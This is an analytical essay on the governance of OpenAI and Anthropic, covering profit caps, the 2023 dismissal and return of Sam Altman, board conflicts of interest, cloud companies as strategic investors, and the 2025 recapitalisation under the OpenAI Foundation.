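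The press had reported some of this correctly before the court documents appeared. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, collected the evidence then available. Altman had said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". He apparently meant the cap for new investors, which fits the multiple of six that Microsoft received that year. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported the yearly rise of 20 percent. OpenAI had not acknowledged the rise when the post appeared, but the Microsoft memo confirms it. The post suggested that OpenAI was better described as a company that negotiated profit caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company", which seems right.

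According to the Daily Journal, Musk claimed that Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps. This is wrong as a description of the contract, since his own lawyers' filing says that returns on that investment were capped at six times the amount invested. But the yearly increase in the cap did make the limit much weaker, and a donor who had relied on the caps could reasonably have objected to it. OpenAI abolished the caps in its October 2025 recapitalisation, having argued that the capped-profit structure had made sense only when one AGI project looked likely to dominate.

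### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board had shrunk to six. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that time, lists three co-founders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent members: Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board answered to no one outside it.

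The directors had been unable for months to agree on new board members. They considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, one of the two advisers in Open Philanthropy's disclosure. Toner said in her deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) that Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup experience instead, and she thought he was stalling. On a board this small, one or two appointments could decide who had the majority.

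On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board said publicly that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but it gave no examples. At the 2026 trial, former directors described a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", Bloomberg Government reported.

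McCauley's deposition is more specific. She agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- His statement that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then its most capable model.
- His failure to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without joint safety board review.
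- His failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- His false report that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- His false statement that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety board review.

The dismissal threatened a pending sale of employees' equity. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they could turn into cash only when the company arranged a sale to outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that investors began to pull out and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. When a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. An employee whose equity was worth $1 million at the old valuation had almost $2.8 million at the new one.

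By 18 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman's team. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left OpenAI. Nadella testified that he had not wanted them to start a separate company or lose staff to recruiters. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs.

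Somebody would have had to compensate departing employees for the equity they left behind. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested equity. Heath notes that this $4 billion stake probably made Sutskever the largest individual holder. Sutskever had supported the dismissal but turned against it. Altman had his job back five days after the dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

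### Why the board gave way

No investor or employee had the legal power to remove the directors, and the directors who left resigned. They most likely did so because investors and employees could still have destroyed the company. Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his return. Sutskever similarly said he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

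*Amoral Drift* had offered much the same explanation before this testimony became public, though it acknowledged that this was speculation. OpenAI's founders had protected the board from ordinary investors, who had no votes and could do little harm by leaving. They had done much less about employees and suppliers who owned a share of the profits and whose departure could cripple the company. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The chapter makes this part of a wider theory of how companies lose their social purpose, but its account of the leverage held by employees and suppliers is convincing without the theory.

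This leverage works even on directors who care only about the mission, because they still need an organisation to carry it out. If the staff and their knowledge had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit might have kept legal control of an almost empty company, while much the same work continued under a board with no duty to humanity. Weiss argues more generally that even directors whose interests perfectly match society's may give in if the company would otherwise fail. By the time Toner and her colleagues decided to resign, it may even have been the right decision for the mission.

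It is harder to say how much the money influenced the staff. They had a lot of money to lose, but some surely admired Altman or thought the board had endangered the work. AI researchers were in such demand that most could have found good jobs without Microsoft, but Microsoft offered them a chance to leave together and continue their work. Nobody found out whether it would have paid $25 billion for the equity they would have given up.

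Another explanation blames the board's handling of the dismissal. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer about why the directors had acted, and called the affair "amateur city". The directors had evidently not secured the support of their main supplier, or even the lasting support of all four directors who wanted Altman out. *Amoral Drift* suggests that they were too far from daily work at OpenAI to predict how the staff would react. They also withheld their best evidence. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots relevant to the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, and an employee who had read about these in November might have been slower to sign the letter.

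Better communication would probably have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. The dismissal would still have endangered the share sale, and Microsoft would still have wanted to keep a team it had spent billions of dollars on. Nadella had lawyers at work within about a day, so a long public argument over the evidence would have come too late to make much difference. More careful directors might have spoken to Microsoft first, but Altman might then have heard of the plan and had time to organise against it.

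The board may instead have been wrong about Altman, and staff and investors may have corrected its mistake. Nadella did not accept the stated reason and suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding. McCauley's list is one side's account, and she gave it by agreeing to points a lawyer put to her. Altman testified that he believed he was completely trustworthy. Someone could accept every item on the list and still think dismissing a successful chief executive without warning was a poor response.

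Even so, the list describes a serious problem, because a nonprofit board that does not run the company depends on the chief executive for information. Three of the six items concern safety reviews, and if Altman did mislead the directors about those, they could not do the job that the 2019 structure gave them. Doubts about the decision explain why people opposed it better than they explain why the board reversed it. In the quoted testimony, neither Toner nor Sutskever says they had been wrong about Altman, and both talk about what would happen to OpenAI. The leverage of staff and Microsoft therefore looks like the main reason for the reversal, and the board's silence made that leverage easier to use.

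### What the voting rule covered

Only a minority of the six directors could hold equity, which meant no more than two, and Sutskever and Brockman both did. Altman could not have held equity as well without breaking the rule. The board counted him as independent, with no financial interest in OpenAI, but in 2023 Toner and her colleagues learned of an investment fund that complicated this.

The rule addressed a real temptation for Sutskever and Brockman. When OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Asked about this under oath, he said that the mission was his primary consideration and money a secondary one that "definitely mattered". His answer closely fits the Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest. The rule sensibly kept him out of votes on payouts and placed little burden on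 OpenAI.

It is less clear whether the rule should have kept Sutskever out of the vote on Altman. OpenAI's wording covered any decision in which the limited partners' interests and the mission might conflict, and dismissing the chief executive shortly before a share sale fits that description fairly well. But the directors needed a majority to act, and without Sutskever only three of the six wanted to dismiss Altman. Read strictly, the rule might have made the dismissal impossible, or else let three people decide it.

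Sutskever's conduct also shows how little an outsider can infer about motives. He first voted against his financial interest, since the dismissal put $4 billion of his equity at risk. He then withdrew his support because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, which would also have wiped out that equity.

The published rule covered stakes in OpenAI's own company but did not mention stakes in its rivals, customers or suppliers. This omission caused trouble well before the dismissal. In 2022 Reid Hoffman co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection, and Sutskever wrote to Altman and Brockman that he felt betrayed. Altman replied by listing Hoffman's merits, including his help in getting the first Microsoft deal done. According to Toner, the board later agreed that a director had too great a conflict if he or she was closely involved with a company training advanced language models that would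 compete with OpenAI's.

In April 2023 Altman told the board that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that it seemed he needed to step down. D'Angelo's company offered Poe, which gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. The company did not train such models itself, so D'Angelo met the agreed standard. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner came to believe that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise OpenAI more actively.

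Toner was on bad terms with Altman by the time she said this. Brockman's argument also had merit, because a director whose other company buys from OpenAI has a private interest in OpenAI's prices and in access to its models. But the episode also shows that executives can use conflict rules to remove an inconvenient supervisor. A clear written standard for outside interests, applied by someone other than the chief executive, would have protected both OpenAI and D'Angelo.

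Gifts to directors were another gap in the safeguards. While Will Hurd, a politician and former board member, was in talks to rejoin the board, Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's political campaign. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Altman did not go ahead. The donation would not have given Hurd a stake in OpenAI, so he could still have voted on everything, including whether to keep Altman.

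The most important conflicts of interest in November 2023 were those of people with no vote on the board. Employees held billions of dollars of equity and could put pressure on the board by threatening to leave. Recusal could not prevent this, because the employees were not asking to take part in the decision. Microsoft had no vote either, but Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think the challenge was safety.

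One of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, pointed out that Nadella also confirmed a duty to maximise Microsoft's profits. Luciano-Adams reports that Taylor testified in reply that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors, and that Toner agreed OpenAI had technically had a say. That is legally correct, but the directors were choosing under the threat of losing the company. McCauley had doubts about Taylor. Altman had proposed him for the board before, and she recalled that Taylor himself might have raised his long friendship with Altman as a possible conflict. The 2019 rule covered only financial stakes, so the friendship did not prevent Taylor from voting on any question about Altman's future.

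## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as investors, suppliers and rivals

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it ran the servers OpenAI depended on and could offer the whole staff new jobs. It was a strategic investor, one that is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the company it funds. Amazon and Google are strategic investors in Anthropic. An ordinary investor mostly wants its shares to rise in value, but a strategic investor also wants the company to buy its services and may not want it to take too many customers from the investor's own products.

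A strategic investor can influence a company without having any votes. If it sells the company computing power, it affects how soon the company can train its next model. If it resells the company's models, it handles part of the company's income and sees what customers pay. It may also compete with the company and profit from what it learns. A licence may let it use the company's technology.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found versions of all these arrangements when they studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies had access to financial and performance data that outsiders lacked, and could use it to build competing products. Some contracts also gave the cloud companies the right to be consulted on decisions. The staff combined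 or anonymised many details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which company had which right.

### What happens to an invested dollar

Suppose Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon gets its dollar back as cloud revenue and still owns the shares. If the computing cost Amazon 60 cents to provide (a figure chosen for illustration), Amazon has paid 60 cents for a dollar's worth of shares, and Anthropic has in effect paid for computing with its own shares.

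The contracts that FTC staff studied required the AI developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff called this circular spending and thought it might be a way for the cloud companies to limit their possible losses.

Anthropic may then use the computing power to serve customers who buy Claude through AWS. These customers pay Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), the cloud companies kept about 16% of such sales in 2025. Anthropic can spend its share on AWS again. Amazon also records a profit whenever new investors value its Anthropic shares more highly. Fortune (2026) reported $16.8 billion of such pre-tax gains for the first quarter of 2026.

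Cloud revenue that began as the cloud company's own investment is poor evidence of demand from anyone else, even though the computing and the customers are real. The arrangement also restricts the AI company's choice of supplier, because buying from the investor was a condition of the investment.

But circular spending explains only a small part of what Anthropic has promised to buy. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the time Anthropic listed its shares, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has conditionally promised up to $15 billion more. Even if Amazon invests that full amount, its money would cover only 30 percent of Anthropic's minimum commitment. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

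Anthropic's contract with the chip designer Broadcom is more fully circular, because Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on its equipment. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. The unpaid rent becomes a loan at 9 percent a year, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt.

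### Microsoft's changing terms with OpenAI

Microsoft once had the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board but never used it, and the 2023 agreements omitted it, according to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while the CMA was investigating the partnership.

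Its commercial rights mattered more. Before October 2025 Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's company was equivalent to 32.5 percent of the shares, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership*. The recapitalisation reduced this to about 27 percent, worth around $135 billion, but removed the cap on its returns. The two companies rewrote their commercial agreement at the same time and again in April 2026:

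| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Microsoft was the exclusive supplier until January 2025, then had first refusal on most new capacity | OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services; Microsoft lost first refusal | Microsoft remains the primary supplier, but OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, but not covering AGI | Runs through 2032 and covers AGI models | Runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
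| Revenue sharing | Each company paid the other a share | OpenAI's payments would continue until a panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Decision that AGI exists | OpenAI alone | An independent panel had to verify OpenAI's claim | No longer affects the licence or the payments |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Microsoft therefore earned more whenever OpenAI sold more, even if OpenAI lost money on the sales. This gave Microsoft a stronger interest in OpenAI's fast growth than its shares alone would have.

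The 2026 revision followed a deal between OpenAI and Amazon, a competing supplier. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. OpenAI probably gained bargaining power once another cloud company wanted its business, but it did so by accepting a second strategic investor.

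### Who decides when AGI has arrived

Microsoft's original licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission. OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, so its nonprofit could, at least on paper, withhold the most powerful technology from its largest investor.

But it also gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying that it had arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. Whether a model qualifies as AGI should depend on evidence about the model, but both companies had billions of dollars at stake in the answer.

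The independent panel of October 2025 was a sensible remedy for that conflict, since it gave the final decision to people outside both companies. However, the same agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if they reached AGI. A finding of AGI by the panel would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which Lockwood notes was otherwise to end in 2030.

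In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their AGI definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) took to mean the end of the AGI clause. Neither company now has much reason to argue over the definition, but the nonprofit can no longer use the contract to withhold AGI from Microsoft. That power may have been weaker than it appeared, because to use it the board would have had to defy the supplier whose job offers to OpenAI staff had helped to defeat the previous board.

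### What Amazon and Google have at Anthropic

Anthropic sold Amazon and Google shares without votes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer. The stakes and minimum purchases below come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*:

| | Amazon | Google |
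|---|---|---|
| Stake after the November 2026 listing | 14.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Value at the offer price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Amount invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum purchases | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, and full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. A contract stops it from converting notes if that would take it above 12 percent. That limit presumably counts shares Anthropic has yet to issue, which would explain how Amazon can already hold 14.6 percent of existing shares. Google has a similar limit of 14.99 percent. Each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits do little to protect Anthropic from either one taking a larger stake.

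Conditions on further funding give investors more direct influence. Amazon will release its additional $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. Even a director with no shares would have a reason to want Anthropic to meet those targets.

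Anthropic also relies on its investors to sell Claude. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic argues that the clouds let it reach customers faster than it could alone, which is plausible given its growth. But it told prospective shareholders that these companies can see its prices and, when computing capacity is scarce, might favour competitors they have invested in. It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

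Microsoft, the largest outside investor in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing and has a contract to supply it with $44.9 billion of computing. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, also plans to invest in OpenAI, which would give two of the three big cloud companies interests in both AI developers. These companies could profit whichever developer succeeds, so neither developer can count on its investor to favor it over the other.

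### What competition regulators concluded

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 because Microsoft might have helped to secure Altman's return to OpenAI. UK merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from actual control of it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019, even without a vote on management. That was too long ago for the CMA to act on the influence alone, so it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control.

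In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, so the CMA had no jurisdiction. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In late 2024 it had also decided not to pursue its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic any further.

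The FTC staff report of January 2025 likewise did not find that anyone had broken the law. It warned that exclusivity terms and technical barriers in the partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, and that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing and engineers. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began the study, said at the time of Anthropic's listing that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

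These findings are useful evidence about influence, but competition law protects markets and has no test for harm to a company's mission. A regulator could be satisfied if several cloud companies competed to supply Anthropic, even if all of them were pressing it to grow faster than it safely could.

### Several suppliers and one total bill

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to their dependence by adding suppliers. In its funding announcement, published by GIC (2026), Anthropic listed computing agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, and said Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. A company with several suppliers is harder to threaten. If Microsoft had been one of four suppliers in 2023, it could not have halted OpenAI by cutting off its servers, and the CMA's reasoning supports the view that OpenAI became more independent as it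 gained alternatives.

The cloud companies also depend on the AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in future sales that four large cloud companies have under contract. A supplier that needs Anthropic's payments to meet its forecasts has good reason not to cut Anthropic off.

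This independence has limits. Anthropic says that moving its work between providers would be costly and slow. Broadcom and Google are also not fully separate suppliers, because Broadcom helps design the Google chips that Anthropic uses. The larger problem is that all the suppliers want Anthropic to buy more computing, even though they disagree about who should win the market. Adding another supplier reduces each one's influence over Anthropic but increases the total Anthropic owes.

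Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts that total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can largely cancel its agreement with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, but an earlier version of its filing showed that about 80 percent of its obligations were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The minimum payments to Amazon and Google alone average about $27 billion a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so these payments average about one and a half times its annualized spending.

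If Anthropic spends less than its agreed minimum with Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Such obligations limit the freedom of a public benefit corporation's directors to put the mission ahead of profit, because the directors cannot choose whether to pay an AWS bill.

How much this matters depends on how long the delay lasts. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It could afford to hold back one model for a few months, and might make up the missing purchases later in a ten-year contract. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed a month-long pause in AI training. The contracts also leave Anthropic free to use computing it has already paid for on safety research.

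If Anthropic decided to stay much smaller, or to stop training more powerful models for several years, it would still owe most of the money but would lack the revenue it had expected to pay with. Google could also withhold funding if Anthropic missed its targets. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants most such measures to apply to the whole industry. Fear of being overtaken might be enough to explain that position, but the contracts also give Anthropic a financial reason for it.

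## Foundation control of OpenAI since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owned only about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, after the recapitalisation. It controls the company through separate Class N shares, which carry the votes to appoint the whole board. Those directors would have to decide whether to slow down for the sake of safety, which would be expensive because OpenAI promised Microsoft another $250 billion in cloud purchases in October 2025.

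OpenAI had first wanted something quite different. In December 2024 it proposed that a PBC would run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to change course, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners that includes Tyler Whitmer, compares the three arrangements, with these main differences:

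| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 percent, plus everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent of the shares, plus a warrant for more |

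### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made its commitments in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office and in a similar Delaware statement, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two attorneys general agreed, subject to conditions, not to object to the recapitalisation, but they did not formally approve it.

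The Foundation holds the Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that consent to create other shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

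Shareholders other than the Foundation also have some power over directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26 percent stake against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would then appoint the replacement. This power is only a weak threat to the Foundation's control for now, but the threat grows whenever new share issues shrink the Foundation's stake.

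The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance profit against the public benefit. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. When they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, they therefore may not consider the revenue lost by waiting.

The rule doesn't clearly cover lobbying, or a cloud contract so large that the company cannot later afford to delay a release, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". A director who wants a quick release can also appeal to the mission, arguing that revenue pays for safety research or that a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead. Such an argument could be sincere, and sometimes correct. The rule therefore restricts directors' reasons more than it restricts their decisions.

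The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the SSC an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive.

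A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who meets that standard. The memorandum also calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and for audit, compensation and nominating committees made up only of independent directors.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal, and the San Francisco Superior Court resolves any dispute over the memorandum. OpenAI's early donors had no such agreement when they tried to enforce its promises.

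### Profits above the caps against a quarter of the shares

Under the old structure, the nonprofit would receive whatever was left after the capped returns. If V is the total value of the company and C the total of the capped claims, that is V − C, or nothing while V is below C. The Foundation now receives 0.26V, whatever the size of V. The two amounts are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74

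so the old terms pay more only if the company is worth more than about 1.35 times the capped claims.

Suppose C is $275 billion, the total that Musk's expert David Schizer calculated for the 2023 agreement. The two sets of terms are then equal at about $372 billion:

| Value of the company (V) | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Foundation's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
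| $372 billion | $97 billion | $97 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI Group at about $500 billion at the time of the recapitalisation, above $372 billion. But the nonprofit had not necessarily lost by the exchange already, because C had grown since 2023 as Microsoft's cap rose by 20 percent a year and later investors added their own claims. If C had doubled to $550 billion, the old terms would pay the nonprofit more only at valuations above about $743 billion.

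The model also treats V as known, but uncertainty about V favours the old terms. If the company is equally likely to end up worth $100 billion or $1 trillion, the old claim is worth either nothing or $725 billion, an average of about $363 billion. A 26 percent stake is worth either $26 billion or $260 billion, an average of $143 billion. A charity might still reasonably prefer the 26 percent stake, since it cannot plan a grants programme around a 50 percent chance of receiving nothing.

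The calculation also leaves out the old nonprofit's own small capped claim and the new share issues that will dilute the Foundation's 26 percent. It doesn't account for profits that arrive over decades being worth less than the same sum today. Most importantly, V might depend on the terms offered to investors. If investors would have refused to finance a capped company, the old structure would have left the nonprofit with a larger share of a much smaller business.

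The model also leaves out the warrant. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI has not published how many shares this could be. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites a report that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion. At that value, the old terms in the example above pay about $3.4 trillion more than the new ones, so the warrant would cover only a fraction of the difference.

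The exchange changed how the Foundation gains from OpenAI's growth. The old nonprofit stood to receive almost none of any extra profit until the company had paid the capped claims, and nearly all of it after that. The Foundation now gains about 26 cents from every extra dollar of value, whatever OpenAI is worth. If halting a release reduced the share price by 10 percent, a $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion, more than 300 times what the Foundation gave in grants in 2025. The Foundation would bear that loss, not any director personally, so recusal could not remove the conflict. The mission-only rule addresses it directly by requiring directors to ignore the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation.

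Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards faster releases. The concern seems less serious for any single release, because the warrant's value depends on the share price after 15 years, which a delay of a few months would barely affect.

### The dispute over the bargain

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the transfer from the nonprofit to investors was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Transformer, he thought a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half of the shares. Part of his argument, according to Obsolete, was that control of the company alone was worth 20 to 40 percent. That part is weaker because the Foundation gave up only some of its control and kept the power to choose the directors. His argument about the profits above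 the caps is stronger, and the example supports it in any case where OpenAI becomes very valuable.

Obsolete asked why OpenAI would fight to remove caps on investors' returns that applied only if it became enormously successful, unless investors now expected that success. OpenAI argued that no single company now looked likely to dominate AGI. It also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly restricts fundraising. But Microsoft's later investments were capped at only six times, and the investors of late 2024 had provided money on the condition that the caps be removed. OpenAI therefore had some reason to think that the caps were deterring investment, although it had raised billions of dollars with them in place.

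The attorneys general gave their own reasons for accepting the exchange. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the terms and said she had worked to secure fair treatment for the nonprofit in both money and access to technology. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that the concessions he had secured would ensure charitable assets were used for their intended purpose. Obsolete objected that the law allowed the change only if it advanced the mission better than the existing structure did, and that OpenAI's political power had influenced the result. OpenAI executives had privately suggested that the company might leave California, though Altman said he had told Bonta it would not.

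Some critics were fairly positive about the Foundation's control. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected, because the Foundation's directors still had a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce. The 2019 structure gave the nonprofit wider authority, but the board's most important decision, to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, was reversed within days. Its authority is now narrower but backed by a state government. The critics are probably right about the money if OpenAI comes anywhere near achieving its ambitions.

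### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

After the recapitalisation, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, so most of its board would have to use that power against themselves or their colleagues. These directors serve the mission in their Foundation role, but as company directors they must balance it against shareholders' returns in every decision outside safety and security. The agreements require them to attend annual training on the difference between these duties.

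OpenAI said that it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". The failed dismissal of Altman gives some support to this reason, because the board that dismissed him knew too little about the company's daily work. Directors who sit on both boards learn about the business first-hand. But they also share responsibility for its commercial plans, so when a safety problem threatens those plans, they are judging their own earlier decisions.

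Both agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He is a prominent AI safety researcher whom the old board had considered appointing in 2023. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, says that his appointment met the requirement but suggests that OpenAI was responding to public anger over its safety practices. Even if it was, he has expertise that the board lacked.

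The California memorandum referred to a "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board, which seemed to mean that someone would leave OpenAI Group's board. Nobody left, because Christiano was a new director. OpenAI had also added two directors to both boards in July. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors therefore sit on both boards.

The two directors who joined in July were David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. In a compliance review published that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

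- Vélez and Vince, through their banks.
- Altman, through his investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor, through Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo, through Quora and its service Poe.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

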